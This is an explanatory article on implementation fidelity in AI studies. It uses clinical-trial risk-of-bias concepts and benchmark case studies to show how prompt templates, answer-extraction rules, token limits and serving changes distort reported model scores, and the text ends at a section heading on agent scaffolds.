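# Implementation fidelity in AI studies: evaluation harnesses, training bugs and silent model updates

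## What counts as a deviation from the intended intervention in an AI study

Implementation fidelity is the degree to which the people running a study delivered the intervention they had planned. The term comes from the evaluation of health and social programmes, and medical statisticians have built a closely related idea into the tools they use to judge clinical trials. Fidelity is also a problem in AI research. An AI study usually reports the effect of a particular model, prompt or training method, and readers attribute the result to it. But the researchers ran it as one part of a large body of software, and a fault or undocumented choice anywhere in that software can change the result even when the published description stays the same.

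In an invented example, two teams test the same language model, Model A, on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the model picks the right option 720 times for each team. The first team's software takes the last option letter in each reply and reports a score of 72.0%. The second team's software looks for the exact word "Answer:" followed by a letter, so it marks as wrong 150 replies in which the model has written something like "so it must be (C)" instead. If those replies are as accurate as the rest, 108 of them were right, and the second team reports 61.2%. Both teams name the same model and benchmark (a standard set of test questions) in their papers.

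### The parts between the plan and the score

The software that read the replies is part of an evaluation harness, which builds the prompts, queries the model, extracts the answers and computes the benchmark score. The two teams differed only in answer extraction, the rule that turns the model's free text into the answer the harness scores. Instead of using free text, some harnesses compare the log probabilities of the options and take the most likely one as the model's choice. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a token, which is a word or piece of a word.

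Before a chat model reads a question, software wraps the question in a chat template. The template is the fixed markup around system messages (the developer's standing instructions), user messages and the model's replies. A harness can apply the wrong template and still run to the end. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer, and a cap on output length can cut the text off before the model gives its answer.

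A model needs a scaffold to take actions such as editing files or browsing the web. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's tools, loop, memory handling and stopping rules. Some papers also call it the harness, so readers have to check whether "harness" means the scaffold or the evaluation harness.

Many researchers test a model without having its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They send requests to an endpoint, the address and model name through which a provider serves a model. That name may be an alias, which the provider may point to another model later, or a snapshot, a dated name that the provider offers as fixed. The serving stack is everything between the request and the output: weights, numerical precision, inference software, hardware, system prompts, filters and routing. A silent update happens when a provider changes what an endpoint serves without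 changing its name or giving notice that users could act on.

In experiments on training methods, the basic unit is the training run, which is one execution of the training code from a starting model to a finished one, with particular data, settings and random seed. The usual deviation is a difference between the method described in the paper and the method implemented in the code.

The intended intervention in an AI study is the model, prompt, settings or training method that the researchers report testing. A deviation is a difference between that and what they actually ran.

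### Fidelity in programme evaluation

Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, define fidelity as the degree to which an intervention or programme reaches people as intended. Dane and Schneider (1998) had earlier called it program integrity, and in *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention* they looked for it in 162 outcome studies of prevention programmes from 1980 to 1994. Only 39 specified procedures for documenting fidelity, and only 13 of those considered variations in fidelity when analysing effects. Lower adherence to the protocol often went with poorer outcomes.

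Evaluators care about deviations from the intended intervention because they make results hard to interpret. If a school programme against bullying shows no effect, the programme may be useless, or the teachers may have skipped half the lessons, and nobody can tell which without a record of delivery. If the programme does show a benefit, that may have come from something the teachers did that wasn't in the manual. Similarly, if a training method fails to beat its baseline, the method may be ineffective, or it may not have been implemented as intended.

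*A modified theoretical framework to assess implementation fidelity of adaptive public health interventions* lists five parts of fidelity: adherence to the programme as described, dose, quality of delivery, the responsiveness of participants, and differentiation, meaning the critical features that set the programme apart. In an AI study, dose corresponds to the number of training steps, or to the number of attempts a model gets at each question. Differentiation matters when a baseline has quietly received part of the new method. In the framework of Carroll and colleagues, measuring fidelity means measuring adherence (content, frequency, duration and coverage), and most of the other parts are factors that raise or lower it. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions in health and social care*, which summarises that framework, adds that complex interventions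 are harder to deliver faithfully than simple ones, and that detailed descriptions help. An agent study with a dozen tools and one paragraph of methods has a complex intervention and too little description of how to deliver it.

### The two effects in RoB 2

Programme evaluators mostly treat fidelity as a quantity to measure. Reviewers of clinical trials ask more narrowly whether a departure from the plan has biased the result. Their standard tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, the second version of the risk-of-bias tool from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) define bias in *RoB 2* as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show.

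An assessor applies the tool to one numerical result at a time and works through five domains: randomisation, deviations from intended interventions, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Each domain has reasonably factual signalling questions, which the assessor answers with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm maps the answers to a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the assessor can override with a justification.

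The domain for deviations has two versions because a trial can estimate two different effects. The effect of assignment (the intention-to-treat effect) is the effect of allocating people to a treatment, whether or not they receive it. The effect of adherence (the per-protocol effect) is the effect of following the treatment as the protocol specifies. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, illustrate the difference with screening. A health system deciding whether to set up a screening programme needs the effect of assignment, which includes the people who never turn up, while a patient deciding whether to be screened needs the effect of adherence.

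The signalling questions differ accordingly. In substance they are these:

| Subject | Effect of assignment | Effect of adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Did participants, carers or the people delivering the interventions know who was in which group? | The same |
| Deviations | If they knew, did departures from the protocol arise because of the trial context? | If they knew, were important non-protocol interventions balanced across groups? |
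| Consequences | Were those departures likely to affect the outcome, and were they balanced between groups? | Could failures in implementation have affected the outcome, and did participants keep to their assigned regimen? |
| Analysis | Did the trialists analyse people in the groups to which they were randomised? If not, could that have changed the result substantially? | Did the trialists use a suitable method for estimating the effect of adherence? |

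Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance* (2019) uses "trial context", the term in the middle column, for the effects of recruiting and engaging participants, and for cases where trial staff undermine the protocol in ways that would not happen outside a trial. Patients also stop taking medicines outside trials, so when a participant does this, it does not bias the effect of assignment. The guidance contrasts this with a trial of two kinds of surgery for oesophageal cancer. The protocol called for one-lung ventilation in both groups, but surgeons usually used two-lung ventilation in the minimally invasive group. Doctors think one-lung ventilation increases respiratory complications. If the surgeons departed from the protocol because of their own beliefs about safety, the comparison is at risk of bias.

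For the effect of adherence, any departure from the protocol that affects the outcome is relevant, whatever its cause. The assessor chooses which kinds to examine: non-protocol interventions, failures of implementation, or non-adherence by participants. The same guidance describes a trial of appendix surgery that is close to what happens in AI. Surgeons were supposed to operate on one group through a single incision, but fewer than half of those patients received the procedure as intended. Surgeons needed extra instruments in 51% of procedures and extra incisions in 10%. The trial found no strong evidence of a difference from standard keyhole surgery. This is a fair estimate of the effect of assigning patients to the new technique, but it may well understate the effect when surgeons perform the technique properly.

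Under either version, a change that fits the protocol is not a deviation, even if the protocol does not discuss it explicitly. Sterne and colleagues give the example of a switch to second-line chemotherapy when a cancer progresses. But protocols are often vague, and one for a cancer trial may never define progression. An AI paper that identifies its model only by an alias has the same problem, because nobody can say afterwards which model would have been a deviation.

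ROBINS-I, the sister tool for non-randomised studies, has changed how it handles deviations. The original version had a separate domain for them, and its questions, reproduced in *Inter-rater reliability and concurrent validity of ROBINS-I*, already depended on whether the assessor wanted the effect of assignment. The first release of version 2, in November 2024, split the domain into two full variants, as in RoB 2. In the text of 20 November 2025, *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*, Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025) removed the domain and covered deviations under confounding, with one variant for the intention-to-treat effect and another for the per-protocol effect. They also say that the next version of RoB 2 will rename its own domain "protocol deviations".

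Confounding matters here because an analyst who wants a per-protocol effect has to account for the people who deviated, and people tend to deviate for reasons that also predict their outcomes. In a study of HIV treatment, for example, patients' immune cell counts influenced the decision to start the drugs.

### Assignment and adherence in AI studies

In a benchmark comparison, the intervention is the model or the prompt, and the test questions correspond to the patients in a clinical trial. Every model usually answers every question, so the design is closer to a crossover trial than to a trial with separate groups. In a training experiment, the intervention is the training method, and each training run is something like one participant.

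Testing a model as served corresponds to estimating the effect of assignment in a trial. Suppose a provider routes some requests to a smaller model at busy times. For a hospital deciding whether to buy access, the routing is part of the product, so the score should include it. In such a study, only departures that the experiment itself created count as deviations, such as a wrong chat template, an output cap no ordinary customer would set, or a burst of test traffic that triggers rate limits. The score describes the service at the time of the test, and a silent update may make it out of date.

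A claim can be about the effect of a system as it ran or the effect of a method correctly implemented, which corresponds to adherence. If an endpoint routes some requests to a smaller model, the routing is part of the intervention when a researcher studies the endpoint, but it is an implementation failure when the researcher uses the same requests to make a claim about the large model's reasoning. A bug in training code is nearly always a deviation, since hardly anyone wants to know the effect of a method as one research group happened to miscode it. Papers easily confuse the two effects by measuring an endpoint and then drawing conclusions about a model, so a reader has to settle which effect a claim is about before deciding whether an oddity in the run was a deviation.

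The direction of the error is harder to predict in AI studies than in medical trials. When patients don't take up a treatment, or cross over to the other one, the estimated effect usually shrinks towards zero. A bug that switches a training method off for half the data might do the same. Other bugs add something that was never part of the method, which can bias the result in either direction.

Awareness of which arm is which can affect an AI study through the engineers who build the harness and the training code, even though a model does not have a patient's hopes for one treatment over another in the sense that matters for a placebo. These engineers deliver the intervention and generally know which arm is theirs. Cochrane's concern about surgeons with firm beliefs applies to them, since a team may debug its own method for weeks and run the baseline once. In medicine, the largest study that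 Cochrane cites linked absent or unclear double blinding to a 23% exaggeration of odds ratios for subjective outcomes, with little evidence of such bias for mortality and other objective outcomes. This suggests that scoring against a fixed answer key may be less prone to bias, but the key cannot correct for one arm having received more care before the scoring began.

Throwing out runs after discovering that they went wrong can seriously bias a study's results. Trialists call this a naive per-protocol analysis. A similar method, the "as-treated" analysis, regroups people by the treatment they received. In a trial of surgery for slipped discs in the spine, only 60% of the surgical group had had the operation after two years, as had 45% of the non-operative group. The intention-to-treat analysis found no evidence of a difference, while an as-treated analysis favoured surgery. In its guidance,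 Cochrane calls the as-treated estimate biased because the patients who had surgery differed substantially at baseline from those who did not.

Agents that crash or time out are likely another case of this. They probably do so more often on hard tasks, so dropping the tasks where it happens raises the score, most of all for the arm that failed most. Unlike trialists, AI researchers can fix the fault and run everything again, provided the endpoint still serves the same model.

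### When a shared deviation is harmless

Let *A* and *B* be the scores that two models would get under the intended intervention, and let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> be the amounts by which a deviation shifts them. The gap that the study observes is

(*A* − *B*) + (*d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>).

The second bracket is the bias, which is zero when the two shifts are equal, however large they are. A deviation is differential if it affects one arm more than another, which makes the bias nonzero.

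Return to Model A, with its true score of 72.0%, and add a Model B with a true score of 68.0%. The true gap is 4.0 points in A's favour. Several things might now go wrong:

- The harness loses 150 questions at random and the team leaves them out of the average. Neither score shifts systematically. The standard error of A's score grows from about 1.4 to 1.5 points, which is noise.
- Both models phrase 15% of their answers in a way that the extraction rule misses. A falls to 61.2% and B to 57.8%. The gap is now 3.4 points, a little too small, but the ranking survives.
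- Model B always writes "Answer:" and Model A does not. A scores 61.2%, B keeps its 68.0%, and the wrong model wins by 6.8 points.

In the last case, both models went through the same harness with the same rule, so the team could truthfully write that it treated them identically. The comparison is still wrong because the models respond differently to the shared fault. The common defence that an error "affects every arm equally" holds only if the error has an equal effect on every arm's scores, and the only way to be sure of that is to measure it.

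Sometimes the intervention itself creates the inequality. Higgins and colleagues describe a placebo-controlled trial in which a new drug causes severe headaches. The headaches lead to more brain scans, which find more symptomless tumours, although the drug causes none. Similarly, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning can make replies longer, so that more of them reach the output limit shared by both prompts and the harness marks the unfinished ones wrong.

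In the assignment version of RoB 2, deviations that arose from the trial context and probably affected the outcome are rated "some concerns" even when they are balanced between groups. AI studies have a further reason to be cautious about balanced deviations, because many of their claims are about a model's absolute score rather than a comparison. If a developer says that a model scores below a danger threshold, a fault that lowers every model's score by ten points is a serious problem even though it affects all models equally.

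### Intervention or measurement

A wrong prompt is a deviation from the intended intervention because it changes what the model received. A wrong extraction rule changes only how the study measured the model's behaviour. RoB 2 puts measurement faults in a separate domain, bias in measurement of the outcome. Higgins and colleagues give the example of portable blood glucose machines that may not read reliably below 3.1 mmol, so a trial using them cannot detect differences in severe hypoglycaemia. A scoring rule that cannot recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format has the same problem.

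That domain deals mainly with differential errors, which are errors related to the intervention a participant received. Blinding the assessor is a principal defence, and Higgins and colleagues regard the result of an automated test as an outcome that knowledge of the intervention is unlikely to influence. A string-matching harness meets this standard because its scoring rule does not use the model's identity. But it can still favour one model, as Model B's win showed, so the domain's more useful question for automated scoring is whether measurement could have differed between groups.

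An evaluation harness can have faults in the intervention or in the measurement of results, and some settings affect both. The instruction "reply with one letter only" makes answers easier to extract, but it also stops the model from writing out its reasoning. An output limit shortens the reasoning and may also cut off the answer. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs and the training code adjusts the model towards higher scores, so the scoring rule is part of the intervention. An answer-extraction bug that would be a measurement fault in an evaluation is therefore a deviation from the intervention when it affects these training scores.

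A practical test is whether the model's output would have been the same without the fault. If so, the team can rescore the saved replies with little extra work. The second team in the opening example could recover its 108 missing answers in an afternoon if it had kept the replies. If the output would have been different, the team has to run the model again. Anyone checking a benchmark result therefore needs the exact prompts and raw replies as well as the scores.

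## Prompt templates, answer extraction and scoring rules

An evaluation harness begins with a record in a data file and ends with a score. Suppose the record holds the question "What causes the Earth's seasons?", a note that B is correct, and these options:

- A. Its distance from the Sun
- B. The tilt of its axis relative to the plane of its orbit
- C. Sunspots
- D. The pull of the Moon

### One question through the harness

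The harness first puts the record into a prompt template, which might open with a line of instructions, add "Question:" before the question and end with "Answer:". Most harnesses can also add worked examples before the question, which are similar questions with their answers filled in. These show the model that a single letter comes after "Answer:". A prompt with five examples is called "five-shot", and one with none is called "zero-shot".

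Even the order of the examples in a prompt can affect the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orderings of the same five examples. The order in the source file gave the lowest accuracy. This shows that "five-shot MMLU" is an incomplete description of a test, though five orders on one model are not enough to estimate how large the effect usually is.

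For a chat model, the harness then wraps the prompt in the model's chat template, which ends with a marker for the start of the model's turn. A base model, which hasn't been trained as a chat assistant, normally gets the prompt as plain text.

The harness sends the prompt along with sampling settings. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. A token limit caps the length of the reply. A stop sequence is a string that ends the reply as soon as it appears.

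A token limit that suits one-letter answers can be too low for problems that require written working. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions, and changed only the limit. Raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the model's score from 51.55% to 93.18% and reduced the share of replies that hit the limit from 59.2% to 0.2%. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode on, a 256-token limit left no room for an answer after the reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%.

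Finally, the harness takes an answer from the reply or from the model's probabilities, compares it with the answer key, scores it one or zero, and averages the scores over all the questions.

### The main scoring paths

Write *x* for the finished prompt and *k* for one of the options. In letter scoring, the harness looks up how probable each option's letter is as the next token and picks the highest:

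choice = the *k* that maximises log *P*(letter<sub>k</sub> | *x*)

In full-text scoring, the harness adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in the option. If option *k* consists of the tokens *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub>, its score is

*S*<sub>k</sub> = log *P*(*w*<sub>1</sub> | *x*) + log *P*(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *x*, *w*<sub>1</sub>) + … + log *P*(*w*<sub>n</sub> | *x*, *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>n−1</sub>)

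Every term in this sum is zero or negative, so longer options tend to get lower scores. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing each option's sum by its number of tokens, so the harness compares *S*<sub>k</sub> / *n*<sub>k</sub>.

In generate-then-parse scoring, the model writes a reply *y* under the sampling settings, and an extraction rule *E* turns it into an answer:

choice = *E*(*y*), which may be empty

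Here are some invented numbers for the question about the seasons.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the text | Total log probability | Log probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Distance | 0.18 | 5 | −8.5 | −1.7 |
| B. Tilt (correct) | 0.30 | 12 | −12.0 | −1.0 |
| C. Sunspots | 0.04 | 2 | −9.0 | −4.5 |
| D. Moon | 0.03 | 5 | −11.0 | −2.2 |

Under letter scoring, the model's answer is B, which is correct. Under full-text scoring without normalisation, its answer is A, because B is twelve tokens long and its total probability is about 33 times lower than that of the shorter A. With normalisation, the answer is B again.

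Suppose that the most probable next token overall is the word "The", with a probability of 0.40, rather than an option letter. Under greedy decoding the model writes, "The tilt of the Earth's axis, so the answer is B." An extraction rule that accepts only a reply starting with an option letter marks this wrong, while a rule that takes the last option letter marks it right. Three of these five procedures give the model the point and two do not, although its weights and the question are the same in all five.

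Letter scoring hides the fact that the model would not have replied with a letter. Length normalisation can favour a long option whose later words are easy to predict. Full-text scoring also depends on how the test's writer phrased the options, since a model that would have said "axial tilt" assigns less probability to the listed wording. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) describes likelihood scores as sensitive to formulation and surface form for similar reasons. It distinguishes methods that show the model the list of options from methods that rank complete statements.

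### The Open LLM Leaderboard dispute

In 2023 these differences caused a public argument. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, investigated and published its findings in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

Three programs for running MMLU were in use. The original code, written by the benchmark's creators at Berkeley and adapted by the LLaMA team, used letter scoring. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) had the model generate an answer and compared that text with the correct letter. The leaderboard ran a harness from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. At that time, the harness used full-text scoring on the letter and answer together.

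The prompts differed too, though only slightly. EleutherAI's version left out the opening line that named the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options, and the original code had no "Question:" label. Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
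| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B ranked third of these five under two of the programs and first under EleutherAI's. There, LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower, while GPT-NeoX-20B scored about seven points higher, clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. The weak models may have gained because full-text scoring depends less on connecting a letter with an option, but this is uncertain because the prompt and the scoring path both differed between programs. The scoring path is still the more likely cause of most of the gap, because HELM and the original code also used slightly different prompts, and their scores for the eight models in the full comparison never differed by more than 2.4 points.

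Hugging Face pointed out that someone who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it with the EleutherAI harness would have compared their 48.8% with the published 63.7% and concluded that the training had failed.

Hugging Face did not name a best method. Letter scoring gave the highest average, but it helps weak models by restricting them to four possible answers. It also requires probabilities that providers of closed models often don't expose. Volunteers rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on its leaderboard.

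This fixed one leaderboard, but developers kept reporting MMLU scores from methods they chose themselves. Google, for example, announced a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra using a method in which the model reasons before answering, and compared it with the 86.4% reported for GPT-4 with ordinary five-shot prompting. Gemini Ultra's own five-shot score was lower, at 83.7%.

In May 2024, Mai and Liang at Stanford published a standardised set of runs in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. They tested 25 models on all 57 subjects, using the same five examples per subject, and released every prompt and prediction. They had the models generate an answer letter instead of using token probabilities, because the interface to Anthropic's Claude 3 and several others did not supply probabilities.

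The Stanford scores were often close to the published ones, and the largest difference was 5.0 points. But all eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 open models scored 0.5 points higher on average, and only one of them, Mistral 7B, fell by more than 0.2. Perhaps the developers of closed models had found prompts that suited their own systems, or perhaps the common prompt suited those systems badly; the scores alone can't show which. Either way, comparing a developer's figure for a closed model with a Stanford figure for an open one would have favoured the closed model by a few points.

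Mai and Liang could not use exactly the same prompt for every model either. Anthropic's interface rejected any Claude 2 request that was not in its own dialogue format, and Claude 3 replied in whole sentences until they added an instruction to answer with only a single letter. Without that instruction, they would have marked Claude 3 down for its answer format and reported the low score as a lack of knowledge of the 57 subjects.

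### One set of replies, several scores

The cleanest way to measure the effect of an extraction rule is to freeze the replies and change nothing else. Verma did this with the replies of Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 GSM8K questions:

- Taking the last number in the reply gave a score of 90.37%.
- Taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%.
- A looser rule searched for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, and used the last number only if it found neither. It gave 54.59%.

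The looser rule often extracted a number from the middle of the working. The full spread is nearly 36 points, but most of it comes from one poor rule. The two more sensible rules differ by 2.5 points, or 33 questions. That difference could still reverse the order of two closely matched models if the choice of rule affects them differently.

A mismatch between the prompt and the scoring path can distort results even more. In another of Verma's experiments, Qwen3-14B answered 1,000 MMLU questions under four configurations. It scored 77.20% when it generated answers inside the chat template with no examples, and 75.20% with five. Letter scoring gave 75.80% on a plain five-shot prompt but 21.10%, below chance, inside the chat template.

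The harness read the probabilities at the wrong position. It compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first token after the template, where the answer letter was expected. The chat format did not reliably put the letter there, so the model might be about to write something else at that point.

This mismatch affected some models much more than others. When Verma repeated the comparison on other families, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, compared with 56 for the Qwen model. He did not find out why. A ranking of the three models from the faulty path would have mainly reflected their chat templates. These are one author's measurements on small and medium-sized open models, so the exact gaps matter less than how much they differ.

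In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in a larger group of models that included leading commercial ones. RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks they examined, has 30,000 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Its software reports three scores for each set of replies, and its developers never chose an official one. Exact match requires the reply to contain only the right answer, prefix match requires the reply to begin with it, and pattern search looks for an option letter in the text. The last column below comes from log-probability scoring, which was not available for the two commercial models. All figures are percentages.

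| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Primus-Merged-8B | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 86.6 |

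Primus-Merged usually gave the correct letter and then added more text, which lowered its score by almost 80 points under exact match. Qwen3.6 beats Gemma-4 by 40 points under pattern search but trails it by 27 under log-probability scoring. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 hardly change.

### The cybersecurity benchmark audit

That table is part of an audit in which Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks totaling 48,662 questions. For each benchmark, they reconstructed the procedures in the paper and in the released code, then compared them on nine settings, including the prompt, token limit, stop sequence and extraction rule. Of the 72 settings, the documentation left 36 undefined and the code contradicted it on 8, so a careful reader could have recovered only 28 from the documentation.

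Where they could, they then changed one setting at a time, and either rescored the stored replies or ran the model again.

The prompt for the 500-question version of CyberMetric includes the instruction "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'". Models are meant to replace the X with the letter of the correct answer, but four of the ten often did not do this. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 questions and Primus-Nemotron returned nothing on 401. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404, and Primus-Merged continued writing the instructions on 343. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, while the median score of the six unaffected models was 91.9%.

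No extraction rule could have found answers in these replies, because they contained none. All four models gave valid replies after the team removed the placeholder. The 90.9-point gap comes from a comparison with other models rather than from scores before and after the fix, so it includes any real difference in knowledge.

The same caution applies more strongly to a 48-point gap on another benchmark, SECURE. On one of its tasks, Primus-Merged answered 950 of 1,072 questions with an explanation or by repeating the list of options. The extraction rule took the first option letter in the response, which was often just the "A" at the top of the repeated list. The auditors had written this rule themselves because SECURE's developers had not released one. The 48 points reflect the benchmark's prompt, the model's way of answering, the auditors' rule and the real difference from other models.

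Other faults came from output limits that had suited older or simpler models. RedSage-Bench ends each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning before its answer, and the reasoning contained a line break, so the harness received empty replies and the model scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% after the auditors removed the stop sequence and allowed replies long enough for it to finish.

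SecEval, another of the benchmarks, allows five tokens per answer, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The harness saved the error messages as if they were replies, found the occasional A, B, C or D in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

How a harness counts unreadable replies can affect a score as much as how it reads the others. Some harnesses divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions. Others divide it by the number of readable replies, which is like dropping failed runs from an average. On a task in which models match software vulnerabilities to categories, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The released code counts only readable replies, so it reports a score of 100.0%, but counting all the questions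 would give 0.2%.

Berriche and colleagues finally reran everything in their own harness, with consistent settings and another language model to read the answers. Of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The particular selection of questions did not explain these moves. When the team resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

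The new rankings aren't necessarily correct, though. The auditors list four of their own choices that others could reasonably have made differently, including using generated answers instead of log probabilities. The headline effects are also the largest in each category. On RedSage-Bench, for example, the largest gap between exact match and prefix match was 79.7 points, but the median across the ten models was 1.3.

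### Whether wording still matters

In most of the faults above, the harness never received an answer or could not parse it. There is weaker evidence that small changes in wording have a large effect on recent models.

Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and collects their results, compared how four software libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that each uses a different prompt. EleutherAI's prompt ends by inviting the model to think step by step, and its library runs at temperature 0 by default. OpenAI's simple-evals instructs the model to end with a line in a fixed format and uses temperature 0.5. The code OpenAI released with its open model gpt-oss instructs the model to give its final answer as a letter and uses temperature 1.0. Groq's openbench uses nearly the same prompt as simple-evals but leaves out the instruction to think step by step.

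When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the average scores ran from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The size of the test explains why. With accuracy around 77%, the standard error of a score on 198 questions is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030,

or about 3 points. For the difference between two independent scores it is larger by a factor of √2, or about 4.2 points. A gap of 6 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and it is the gap between the highest and lowest of several settings, which would be fairly wide even if the settings made no difference.

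This calculation treats the two runs as if they had used different questions, but both used the same 198, so a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive. Epoch's more direct evidence is that scores varied by about as much across repeated runs of the same implementation. It also found that developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs, even though everyone used their own prompt.

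Still, by the same rough calculation, a test of this size would find a true difference of 5 points significant only about one time in five. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reproduced MMLU and three science and engineering benchmarks and found that prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, with opposite effects on different types of task. A prompt that helps on one benchmark may therefore hurt on another, so developers cannot fix the problem by agreeing on whichever wording gives the highest score.

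Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from failures in answer extraction. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They traced much of the variation to log-likelihood scoring and to rigid answer matching, which rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When a new prompt changes how a model phrases its answers, the matching rule may reject more or fewer correct ones.

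The audit found a similar effect when it tested temperature on CyberMetric. The benchmark's paper specifies random sampling at temperature 1.0, but the released code specifies neither, so it uses greedy decoding. Switching from greedy decoding to temperature 1.0 changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 by 0.2 points each. It raised Primus-Merged from 17.2% to 57.2%, because the model more often got past the placeholder and wrote an answer.

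The effect of formatting also seems to depend on model size. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of marking off the code in a Python programming test. The plainer format raised the score of the model with 0.8 billion parameters by up to 6.2 points, but changed the scores of models with seven to nine billion by between −1.4 and +2.0 points.

For a capable recent model on a simple question-and-answer test, the exact wording of the prompt usually matters little unless the claim rests on a few points. Incompatible templates, short token limits, stray stop sequences and brittle extraction rules are more dangerous, and they affect better models too. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval because of a token limit, and Qwen3.6 scored zero on RedSage-Bench because it reasons before it answers, which older models did not do. These faults tend to leave obvious signs, such as empty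 replies or a score below chance. But an extraction rule that misses one in twenty of a single model's correct answers leaves no such sign in the score, and neither does a prompt that happens to suit one model best. Agents' prompts come as part of a scaffold and can have much larger effects.

### Reproducing a known score first

Researchers can catch many of these faults by testing the harness on a model with a published score and documented settings before using it for anything new. If their score differs from the published one, they look for an explanation.

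Xue and colleagues adapted ordinary language models into diffusion models, which fill in the tokens of a text in flexible order instead of strictly from left to right. To compare their results with four existing diffusion models, they tested those four with their own harness. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference between their scores and the published ones was about 2 points. Two of the differences were about 13 points each, both on programming tests.

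Xue and colleagues attributed the two gaps to differences in generation and in the processing of replies. For Dream-7B on the HumanEval test, the original developers had used random sampling and a separate program to clean up the code. For Dream-Coder-7B on the MBPP test, they had scored 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used 500. The explanations are plausible, but the firmest proof would be to reproduce the original scores using the original settings.

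Xue and colleagues applied the same rules to every model, and their published check lets readers see how much the results depend on that choice. On HumanEval, their own nine-billion-parameter model scored 64.0% after the shorter of its two training runs. Dream-7B scored 44.5% in their harness and 57.9% according to its developers, so the new model's lead is 19.5 points with the first score and 6.1 with the second.

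How closely a reproduced score should match the original depends on the number of questions in the test. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 4 points, and a 2-point gap between two runs means little. The MMLU test set has 14,042 questions and a standard error of about 0.4 points. Xue and colleagues got 71.45% for Dream-7B on MMLU, where its developers had reported 69.5%. That 1.95-point gap is much too large to be chance, so the two procedures must have differed.

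A successful check covers only what the researchers tested. Verma's mismatched scoring path lowered Mistral-7B's score by just 1.6 points, so a team that checked its harness on Mistral alone could have missed the problem and reported a score of 21% for the Qwen model. The check therefore needs to include at least one model from each family being compared. If a new model has no published score to match, researchers can read a sample of its raw replies and count how many have no readable answer.

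## Agent scaffolds and test environments

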